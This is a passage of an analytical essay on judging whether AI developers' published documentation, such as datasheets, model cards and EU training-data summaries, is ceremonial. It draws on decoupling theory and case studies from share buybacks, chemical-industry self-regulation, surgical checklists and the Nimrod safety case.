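The rival explanation that an assessor is most likely to misjudge is that the developer's practice was already sound. Such a developer may fill in its datasheet late, change nothing as a result, and still have told the truth. Rozeboom, in *Corporate Sincerity*, argues that a company's statement is sincere when the company means it to express certain values and those values, as they work in practice, guide the statement. If that is right, the values should also show up in decisions that no template covers. But some of the best decisions leave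 no visible trace. Do-Ngoc and Carmel report that one team kept photographs out of its tool for workers, and they warn that assessments can miss what a team chose not to collect. Dated notes on rejected options would therefore support such a developer's case better than a longer datasheet.

The remaining rival explanation is that the developer refuses to comply. In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver described five ways organisations respond to outside pressure, in order of increasing resistance. They apply to datasheets roughly as follows. Acquiescence means filling in the sheet as its designers intended. Compromise means answering some questions and bargaining over the rest. Avoidance, which includes decoupling, means hiding the failure to conform or shielding the work from inspection. Defiance means openly rejecting the requirement. Manipulation could mean lobbying to rewrite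 the template or recruiting the developer's critics.

Oliver expected organisations to acquiesce when they saw a benefit and depended on whoever was asking, and to resist when different groups made conflicting demands. AI developers do face conflicting demands, for example when a customer wants details of a safeguard that security specialists would rather keep from attackers.

A defiant developer has no gap between policy and practice, because it has not promised anything. Biddle and colleagues make the same point about ethics washing, which requires a company to advertise its ethics. A defiant developer may behave worse than a company with a ceremonial datasheet, but outsiders at least know that it has promised nothing. Companies can also mix these responses within one document. "We do not disclose the sources of our data" is small-scale defiance, while a vague paragraph about consent on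 the next page may be avoidance.

### Whether there is a gap at all

All of these explanations assume that a company's principles and its practices are separate. Writers on responsible AI have long described a gap between the two. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons for the gap, including a divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools, and proposes impact assessments to close it.

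Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think it is misleading to speak of bridging a gap between principles and practices. The metaphor suggests that principles and practices are separate and fixed, and that a straight line leads from one to the other. In fieldwork at three startups that had AI in their portfolios and were reworking both their principles and their practices, they found that the two were integrated, influenced each other in no fixed order, and rested on values that changed with time and circumstance. If that is normal, an assessor who compares a published policy with daily work may be measuring a gap that does not exist.

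The best reply is that decoupling is a hypothesis about a particular organisation, and it may be false of that organisation. An assessor would presumably have found that policy and work were coupled at the three startups. One would also most expect coupling at companies that are actively reworking their principles, and startups are usually small enough for the people who write the principles to talk to the people who build the product. Coupling is less safe to assume at a large developer with separate policy, legal and research departments.

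Ruster's later work supports this reply. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, treats the relationship between theory and practice as circular, as when a helmsman steers, watches the effect and steers again. The same article cites a study of large American companies in the 1990s, which found that most had adopted inexpensive ethics policies and codes but varied greatly in whether they acted on them. Ruster describes many of those codes as largely symbolic. So principles and practice can shape each other in some companies while a code goes unused in others.

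The objection still improves the test. If practice can reshape policy, a company can close a gap by rewriting its policy to match what it already does. An assessor who compares only the current policy with current practice will then find no gap, so the records of both need dates. The assessor also can't tell from a single "gap" where a concern was lost. In the interviews by Do-Ngoc and Carmel, who build on Ruster and Davis, some concerns never occurred to anyone, and others lost out to competing priorities. Some people lacked the means to act, or passed the responsibility to whoever came next. Other concerns made it into a design that nobody used. More training in ethics might help people notice concerns, but it would do little for someone who already sees the problem and has no authority to act on it.

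### Can the theory be refuted?

Completeness is useless as evidence if complete and empty forms both count as signs of ceremony. Someone determined to find ceremony can interpret a complete, polished form as an elaborate display of good faith, and an empty one as a sign that nobody took the exercise seriously. If ceremonial developers are just as likely as others to fill in a form completely, a complete form should not change anybody's mind.

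Loose vocabulary makes this easier. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* argues that the word "institution" covers different phenomena, such as an organisation that people have come to value for itself and a response to expectations to conform, and that these need different theories. "Decoupling" has a similar problem now that it includes policies that companies follow to no effect. An assessor who finds that engineers did follow the datasheet procedure can always claim instead that the procedure achieved nothing. That may be true, but it is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

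The remedy is to decide in advance which kind of decoupling is at issue and what would count against it. For a single developer, a series of dated decisions that changed because of template questions would count against decoupling. It would not refute the general theory, which allows for some organisations whose work stays in line with their documents. Refuting that theory would require its predictions to fail more broadly, for instance if the gaps between documents and work across many developers were unrelated to how much outsiders could see, or if publishing a document brought no approval.

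The second of these would make a feasible experiment. Meyer and Rowan suggested testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections, particularly in societies where such projections are customary. An AI version might show corporate buyers two descriptions of the same model, one with a model card that contains no useful information. If the card made buyers no more willing to purchase, the theory could no longer explain why companies publish such cards.

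### Weighing clues with odds

Most clues fit more than one explanation, so it helps to ask how many times more likely each clue is if the documentation is ceremonial than if it is not. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an assessor looks at one developer's datasheet and starts at even odds, meaning that ceremony seems as probable as all the rival explanations combined. Each clue then multiplies the odds by that number.

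| Clue | Effect on the odds of ceremony | Odds afterwards | Probability of ceremony |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Vague answers | Twice as likely under ceremony: × 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Drafting after the release decision | Three times as likely under ceremony: × 3 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| A record of a dataset dropped because of a template question | Eight times as likely without ceremony: ÷ 8 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |

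The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both numbers. Odds of 6 to 1 give 6/7, or 86%, and odds of 0.75 to 1 give 0.75/1.75, or 43%. One good record has outweighed two suspicious features of the document, but the assessor is now close to undecided.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the clues are independent within each group, so that late drafting makes vague answers no more or less likely among ceremonial developers, or among the others. That assumption is doubtful. A policy officer who writes the datasheet after the release decision may be vague simply because nobody remembers the details. In the extreme case, vagueness adds no evidence once the assessor knows that drafting was late. The first two clues then give 3 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, and the record brings the odds down to 0.375 to 1, or 27%, compared with 43% if the same fact is counted twice.

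The multipliers also depend on which rival explanations are plausible. Vague answers might be twice as likely if the documentation is ceremonial as under a mixture of all the alternatives. But a developer with valuable secrets would be vague too, so if trade secrecy were the only serious alternative, the multiplier for vague answers might be close to 1.

Finding no record should also change the odds, but by less. Suppose that 40% of non-ceremonial developers and 5% of ceremonial ones could produce such a record, which would give a factor of eight. Then 60% of the first group and 95% of the second could not. Finding no record would therefore multiply the odds that a developer is ceremonial by 95/60, or about 1.6, raising them from 6:1 to 9.5:1, a probability of about 90%.

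The strength of this evidence therefore depends heavily on how the assessor obtained the record. A developer that chooses its own example can search hundreds of projects for a single case in which a template question made a difference. If 35% of ceremonial developers could find such a case, compared with the same 40% of other developers, the record would be only slightly more likely to come from a non-ceremonial developer than from a ceremonial one. The odds of ceremony would fall only from 6 to 1 to 5.25 to 1, a probability of 84%. An assessor who picks the projects at random, before the developer knows which will be chosen, has much better reason to use the factor of eight.

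## How often formal practices stayed on paper in other industries

The even odds in the last example were invented. An assessor can get a better starting point from industries where researchers have measured whether organisations followed their policies. The findings can't be combined into a general rate, because the researchers measured different things, such as shares bought, chemicals released and patients who died. But they give some idea of how common unfulfilled policies are and which organisations are most likely to have them.

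### Buyback plans and the shares companies bought

In the late 1980s, large investors were pressing American companies to prove that managers served their shareholders. One way was a share buyback, in which a company buys its own shares with spare cash that managers might otherwise spend on acquisitions or perks. The board approves a written plan that sets the number of shares, the company announces it, and the share price usually rises. But the plan does not say exactly when the company will buy, and the company may buy few shares or none.

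Researchers had mostly studied decoupling in single organisations. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized companies, so decoupling can be measured as a proportion. The companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the preceding five years. On average, companies had left 57% of the shares authorised under their earlier plans unbought. Westphal and Zajac had previously studied long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie chief executives' pay to company performance. In 54% of cases, the company never granted any shares under the plan.

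Companies completed less of their announced stock buybacks when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac's measures of this power included whether the chief executive also chaired the board and how many directors had joined during the chief executive's tenure. A buyback uses up cash that a chief executive could otherwise control, so a powerful chief executive has a reason to let the plan lapse and is able to do so.

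Companies also bought back less stock if they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own buyback or incentive plans, especially if the chief executive was powerful. A company that had left its own incentive plan unused was more likely to neglect its buyback plan. Westphal and Zajac conclude that executives learn from their own and other companies' experience that a policy can win approval without being carried out.

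These effects are fairly small. In an average year, companies bought 9% of the shares still available under a plan. When the chief executive's power was higher by about one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, that figure was only 0.4 percentage points lower. Knowing who controls the board should therefore shift an assessor's expectation a little, but it cannot replace looking at what the company did.

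A company may also sincerely intend to buy back its shares and then need the cash for a lawsuit or a price war. Westphal and Zajac accept this, but argue that such events are largely random and so can't explain why companies with powerful chief executives bought less. According to *Some Stock Repurchase Plans Just Empty Promises* (2009), a news report on later research, the finance professor David Ikenberry found that some companies do announce buybacks they never plan to make, but that such "phantom" programmes are rare. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns what companies did and the second what they intended. An assessor might reasonably start near even odds that a company will leave much of an unenforced policy undone, but should give much lower odds that it never meant to carry the policy out.

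Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined over 400 corporations across ten years and found that share prices could rise when a company adopted an incentive plan, even if it never used the plan. Adopting a plan for show also made more substantial board reforms less likely. Their 2001 article found that companies with more shares held by pension funds, banks and other institutions completed less of their announced buybacks, although this link weakened in the fuller models. This suggests that even an expert audience with money at stake may reward an announcement without checking what follows.

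### Responsible Care and the chemical industry's emissions

The American chemical industry had a worse reputation to repair. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

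The codes specified practices for members to follow but not results to achieve. One called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company chose its own target, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year and submitted a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) was published.

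King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size, sector and year. This avoids penalising a company just for being large or making something that is dirty to produce.

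Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were companies with well-known names, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the program failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed them down.

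The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A member could have truthfully reported large reductions and credited them to Responsible Care, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the credit was doubtful. This is a good reason to be wary of any claim of improvement "since we adopted this policy". The programme may still have helped indirectly, since non-members improved faster after 1990, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to them.

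The study has important limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The codes also covered matters such as emergency planning, where members might have done better. Most importantly for the theory, King and Lenox measured emissions but not whether companies followed the codes. Some members may have ignored the codes (policy-practice decoupling), while others may have followed them diligently with little effect on emissions (means-ends decoupling). The emissions data can't distinguish between the two.

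Public data did not prevent either. Anyone could look up a factory's emissions, but to compare factories fairly, King and Lenox had to match thousands of them to a business directory, estimate their size and assign weights to 246 chemicals. When a disclosure takes a specialist months to interpret, it puts little pressure on a company until somebody does that work.

Responsible Care then changed. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

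King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less economic competition, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference was due to sanctions. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who are independent enough to be impartial and have enough access to know what is going on.

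### Promises under surveillance and promises under threat

Threatening penalties does not always make a commitment more reliable. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which improved their compliance after committing to self-regulation. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

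These two results are compatible because a threat and an inspection can affect a company in different ways. A manager who promises reform to avoid a penalty may have what he or she wanted once the regulator accepts the promise. Regular inspections continue after that, and if they also cover competitors, a company that keeps its promise need not worry that its rivals are saving money by breaking theirs. Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can support or undermine an organisation's own motivation to comply.

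Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. The companies that most needed to reform were thus the least likely to do so through self-regulation. This may help explain why Responsible Care, which had a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, achieved so little.

This evidence doesn't prove that removing a threat would make a given company more honest, because facilities that volunteer without being threatened may already be better run. That matters to a regulator deciding whether to make threats, but less to an assessor, who only wants to predict which promises a company will keep and can use the circumstances of a promise to do so whether or not the threat itself affects honesty.

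### A checklist that seemed to save lives, and then did not

A surgical safety checklist resembles a datasheet more than a buyback plan does, because its value depends on people stopping to answer questions while they can still act on the answers. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms that it has the right patient and that all its members know each other's names and roles.

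Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, and deaths fell by nearly half. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant reduction in deaths or complications there.

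| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Patients or procedures before the checklist | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after it | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, falling to 0.8% | 0.71%, falling to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, falling to 7.0% | 3.86%, falling to 3.82% |

The obvious explanation is a lack of engagement in Ontario. In the eight hospitals, local teams who had agreed to take part introduced the checklist to their colleagues and trained them to use it. In Ontario, many surgeons and nurses encountered the checklist as an official requirement, and a hospital could report full compliance if someone had ticked the boxes. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, that the checklist had probably failed there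 because teams did not really use it, even though hospitals reported very high compliance.

This may well be right, but the Ontario study can't confirm it, because the researchers worked from hospital records and did not watch operations. It would be circular to infer from the disappointing results that nobody used the checklist properly, and then use that to explain the results. The case for engagement would be much stronger if observers had found that deaths fell only in the hospitals where teams held real conversations.

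There are several other explanations:

- Ontario's figures are compatible with a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, and the study compared only three months before the checklist with three months after it.
- Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. In the earlier trial, deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The clear reduction was at the four in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%.
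- The earlier trial may have overstated the benefit. It compared patients before and after the change, with no control group over the same period, so other improvements could have contributed. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them.

Lack of engagement therefore plausibly explains part of the difference, but this has not been established. Even with the checklist in use in the successful trial, more than four in ten patients missed at least one of the six basic safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked, though the share who received all six had risen from 34% to 57%.

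The problem in Ontario was policy-practice decoupling if teams ticked boxes without having the conversations, and means-ends decoupling if they had the conversations but patients fared no better. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a systematic review (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), agrees with Bromley and Powell that monitoring makes means-ends decoupling more likely. One of its examples is the British police, who adopted part-time working and ended up with only slightly more part-time posts. But the Ontario case suggests that monitoring does not always have this effect, because officials who monitor the form and not the conversation it is supposed to prompt may just get more completed forms.

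### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and reached a very hot air duct. Between 2001 and 2005 BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had written a safety case for it for the Ministry of Defence. A safety case is a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

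The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The duct ran close to places where fuel could collect, and the risk had built up over decades as engineers added a cooling system and then equipment for refuelling in flight. The safety case was meant to find such dangers, and anyone who systematically asked where fuel might leak and what could ignite it should have identified this one.

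Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's project team delegated the work to someone too junior, did not supervise it properly, and accepted the result. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was supposed to be an independent adviser, signed off the work without checking it adequately.

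In this case, three organisations handled the document, and each could take comfort from the involvement of the other two. An assessor would have learned much more by counting the hazards still open, which anyone who read the document closely could do, than by counting the signatures, which would only have been reassuring.

The case also bears on one rival explanation for a thin document, that the developer's practice was already sound. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case seem to have sincerely believed that their aircraft was already safe, and because of this they did not look hard enough to find out that they were wrong. A developer's sincere confidence in its own practice is therefore not evidence that the practice is sound.

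One accident can't show how often this happens. Inquiries follow crashes, so nobody examines the equally careless safety cases of aircraft that never caught fire. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who know the aircraft write them in-house. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

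### How a ritual became a working policy

In *From Ritual to Reality*, Tilcsik (2010) followed a government agency in a formerly Communist country over many years. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted a formal budgeting system that was supposed to allocate money by rule. Its senior officials, who had made their careers under Communism, kept allocating money at their own discretion and used the new system for show.

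To keep up the appearance of following the policy, however, the officials needed employees who could operate the system, so they hired younger people with the right training. Many of these recruits believed in rule-based budgeting. As the recruits grew in number and influence and the older officials left, the agency began to budget the way its policy described, a result that the officials who hired them had not intended.

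This example covers only one agency, and the change depended on years of staff turnover. But a company that hires a documentation team to produce reassuring text may also bring in people who take the safety questions seriously, and an assessor can check whether they gain influence over the company's work. If they are still only writing reports several years later, the documentation is probably still ceremonial.

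### Starting expectations for an AI developer

Across these cases, policies tended to stay on paper when powerful people inside the organisation stood to lose by carrying them out, and when outsiders rewarded adoption without checking what followed. This was more likely if the organisation had a poor record or had made the promise to escape a penalty. Crilly and colleagues' comparison of multinationals also suggests that insiders' motives and what outsiders can see both matter, though some of those companies were muddling through rather than deliberately evading their policies.

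If a developer's policy requires its leaders to give something up and no informed outsider checks it, a 50% chance of decoupling seems a reasonable starting estimate. An assessor could start lower if inspectors regularly examine the work itself or if the developer has kept similar promises before, and higher if it has quietly dropped them. These adjustments are a matter of judgement. Researchers choose to study industries where they suspect decoupling, so their figures may well be higher than the average for all formal policies.

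The comparison fits some AI documents better than others. In a frontier safety framework, as in a buyback plan, a company states what it will do, and an assessor can compare that with what it did. A datasheet mostly describes a dataset, so a company can fill it in accurately without promising anything. Datasheets are more like surgical checklists, for which the evidence on engagement is least certain.

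Decoupling is also harder to measure at AI developers. Westphal and Zajac could count shares bought back and King and Lenox could measure emissions, but AI has no accepted unit for the harm a safety document prevents. A developer may release several models in the time it took researchers to follow a single buyback plan. Only a dozen or so developers have published frameworks, too few for the kind of statistical analysis that found small effects across 412 companies.

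The small number of frontier developers may make self-regulation easier, as it perhaps did in nuclear power, but they compete much harder than nuclear operators did. Westphal and Zajac's work on shared directors suggests that executives learn from other companies that a policy can win approval without changing anything. The same could happen among AI developers, who hire each other's staff and read each other's documents. Their documents would then be poor evidence about one another, because if five companies had the same empty section, the other four might have learned from the first that nobody would object.

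## Judging the document itself: complete, specific or boilerplate

The published document is the easiest evidence to get, so an assessor can start there. For each question in the template, the assessor can check whether the developer gave any answer, then whether the answer is specific, and finally whether it addresses the question. A specific answer includes names, numbers or dates that somebody could look up or dispute.

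Suppose a template asks which websites a developer's crawler visited most. A blank box fails because it gives no answer. "A broad range of public sources" is an answer, but it is too vague to be shown false. A website's owner could test the claim "Our crawler obeys robots.txt", but it describes how the crawler behaves, not where it went. Only a list of websites answers the question specifically enough to be tested.

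Boilerplate is standard wording that a developer reuses from one document to the next, so nobody can recognise it from a single document. It is harder to spot because it can be fluent, relevant and true. One way to find it is to take two of the developer's documents, swap the model names, and see whether anything becomes false.

### How two training summaries scored

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data on an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to mark these summaries. It breaks the six-page form into 242 metrics, such as whether the developer gives a link for every large public dataset it lists. For each metric, an evaluator awards one mark if the summary meets the requirement, half a mark if it partly does, and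 none if it doesn't, then multiplies the mark by a weight. The weight is 1 for giving the date of the last update and 20 for listing every large public dataset.

The marks are used to calculate two percentages. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether readers can easily access, navigate and understand the document.

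By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five documents to score. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. A data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%.

| Part of the summary | Apertus, transparency | Phi-4, transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole (version, date, structure) | 87% | 87% |
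| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Crawled data | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 52% |
| Overall | 92.9% | 33.3% |

The two documents tie in the first row and nearly tie in the second. Someone who checked only that each developer had published a dated document with the model's name and other basic details would rate them about equal. The documents differ almost entirely in their answers about data.

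Some of those answers are missing from the Phi-4 file, including the whole section on user data. Others are there but don't address the question. For example, the answer to whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model is that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". This may well be true, but a reader still doesn't know whether Microsoft used such data. The invented policy officer at the language-learning company gave much the same kind of answer when asked about consent.

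Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the file as its official summary. It is titled only "Data Summary", and nothing in it indicates that it is the document the AI Act requires. They scored it because its structure closely resembles the template's and anyone looking for the summary among the model's files would probably take it for one. If Microsoft didn't mean it as the official summary, the low score is poor evidence that the company filled in the official form for show. The answer about obeying the law is irrelevant either way.

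High scores also need careful interpretation. Apertus earned several of its full marks by clearly stating that a section did not apply. Bria 3.2, another of the five, scored 87%, but it was trained only on licensed data, about which the template asks relatively little. A developer that crawls the web, buys private archives and trains on its customers' conversations has many more questions to answer, and so more chances to lose marks. Blankvoort and colleagues also counted optional questions as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who volunteered more, so a company can lose marks without breaking any rule.

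The evaluators scored "correctness", one part of the transparency score, by reading published documents. They did not inspect training data, so a high score does not mean they verified the documents' claims. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a later evaluation of an OpenAI summary by the same team, gave the section on public datasets 100% for correctness and 0% for clarity. Evidently, a vague answer can get full marks for correctness largely because nothing in it looked wrong.

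### Answers from a large developer

The team's public tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has grades for 64 summaries. Every A or A+ for transparency went to a smaller developer, such as Pleias or OpenLLM France. The graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all got C or C+, so the grade is almost no help in deciding which of these five companies takes the template most seriously.

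The individual answers are more informative. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 scored 67.6% for transparency and 47.5% for usefulness. AI Accountability Lab explains that it lost marks mainly because it gave high-level information where the template encourages detail. The answers below come from a slightly later version, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026).

| What the template asks for | OpenAI's answer, in brief | Is it specific? | Does it address the question? |
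|---|---|---|---|
| The crawler's name | GPTBot | Yes | Yes |
| The AI models that generated synthetic data | Its own models, "including GPT-5.4" | Partly | Yes |
| A list of large public datasets | "Includes text from Common Crawl", a free archive of web pages | Partly | Partly, with one dataset named |
| The most relevant domain names crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources | No | No |
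| Whether it has licensing agreements with rights holders | A box marked "Other", with a note on partnerships | No | No |
| How it removes illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | Partly | Partly |

OpenAI put something in each of these boxes, so a check for completeness would find no fault. The answer on domain names is the clearest failure because it names no domains. A newspaper could not tell from it whether OpenAI had crawled its website.

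Some of the vagueness comes from the template. The policy group Open Future writes in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that it had proposed that developers give precise figures for the size and composition of their datasets, but the EU's AI Office settled for broad ranges. The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", a token being a word or part of one. OpenAI ticked that box, which was all the form required. An assessor should therefore compare the answers with the blank template, and blame the developer only for those that are vaguer than the template requires.

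Secrecy or legal caution would explain many of these answers about as well as ceremony does. OpenAI is specific about its own models and its crawler's name, which website owners need in order to block it, but vague about which sites it crawled, where it got private data, and whether it has licences. A competitor or a publisher with a copyright claim could use the missing details.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the answer on illegal content. A competitor would gain very little from learning whether OpenAI uses the filters it "may" use. The answer also gives no figure for how much illegal material the filters miss, which is the kind of omission the theory of decoupling predicts. But the template doesn't call for such a figure, and a cautious lawyer might well have added the "may".

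### Three summaries with nearly the same text

OpenAI's summaries share a good deal of boilerplate. The company last updated its summary for GPT-5.5 on 29 July 2026 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on 30 July. It followed with the summary for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September. The descriptive answers in all three are almost word for word the same. In each, for example, OpenAI says it partnered with third parties to access data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" to improve that model. All six OpenAI summaries that the AI Accountability Lab has graded got the same pair of grades.

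The sections on data in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) both open with the stock phrase "Like OpenAI's other models".

This fits the theory's prediction that documents will resemble each other more than the work does. But OpenAI may simply use much the same crawler and filters for every model, and accurate descriptions of the same process ought to be alike. Reused text is evidence of ceremony only if the work changed and the text didn't, and readers can't tell that from the text alone.

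The few details that differ therefore deserve more attention than the repeated text. Apart from names and dates, OpenAI changed the list of models that generated its synthetic data. It reported between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video data for GPT-5.2, and more than 1 million hours for the two later models. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 it said that it had been collecting crawled data since about 2018, but for GPT-6 Astra it gave a starting date of about March 2013. OpenAI may have added older data or corrected a mistake in the earlier documents. Either way, somebody seems to have looked at that entry again, and an assessor could ask OpenAI why the date changed.

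### Model cards on Hugging Face

The most basic problem among smaller developers on Hugging Face has been that many models had no card at all. A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues covered 32,111 pages of documentation on the site. Blankvoort and colleagues summarise its findings: only 44.2% of models had a card, and the documentation mostly did not follow established guidelines on structure and content.

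Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) later looked more closely at what the cards contain. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, they read 100 cards from the site and rated each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. More than 80% had nothing on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

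The theory would predict the contrast between full technical sections and thin safety sections, but there is a simpler explanation. A developer already knows a model's architecture and can write it down in a minute. Safety tests take time and money, and a student who shares a small model may have run none, in which case "absent" is an honest answer.

Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documents they examined. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A missing standard heading is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, and an assessor should look for the information itself.

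The largest of these studies seems at first to show mostly empty forms. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to produce a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's ingredients, for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every record had all the required fields, but on average the records contained only 19.5% of the information they should have had from the model card, such as limitations and safety risks. Nearly all had an entry in the description field, but few descriptions had any real content.

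The required fields include the record's own serial number and format version, which the software fills in automatically, so a perfect score on those fields shows only that the software works. The software may also have missed information that a developer had put in an unusual place, which is quite likely on a site with so many section names. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that tens of thousands of developers had written their documentation only for show.

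The fields that depend on the developer are better evidence. About 73% of the records contained a licence and 39% named a dataset. The study also supports the concern that led the datasheet's designers to reject automatic completion, because software can now produce a formally complete record for a model whose developer answered none of the questions.

### The Transparency Index and its falling average

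The best-known comparison of large developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

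The fall in the average score from 58 to 40.69 overstates how much less companies disclosed. The indicators changed in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, states that the researchers made several of them harder to meet. Four companies also joined the index that year and scored only 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

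Companies also cooperated less. In 2024 all nine companies that appear in both editions wrote their own reports for the index. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so a lower score may partly reflect a company's unwillingness to help.

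However, some disclosure did decline in ways that a change of indicators can't explain. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

This retreat looks more like refusal, which Christine Oliver calls defiance, than ceremonial decoupling. A company that was decoupling would keep filling in the form but make sure its answers revealed nothing. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the entry for OpenAI's five largest sources of public datasets is just "Not disclosed", which scored 0.

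The EU summary for GPT-5.5, by contrast, does name Common Crawl, but it doesn't make clear how many other large datasets OpenAI used. A full answer to the index's question would have listed them. A developer can openly refuse to answer a question on one form and partly answer it on another, so an assessor who wants to know a company's general attitude should look at more than one of its documents.

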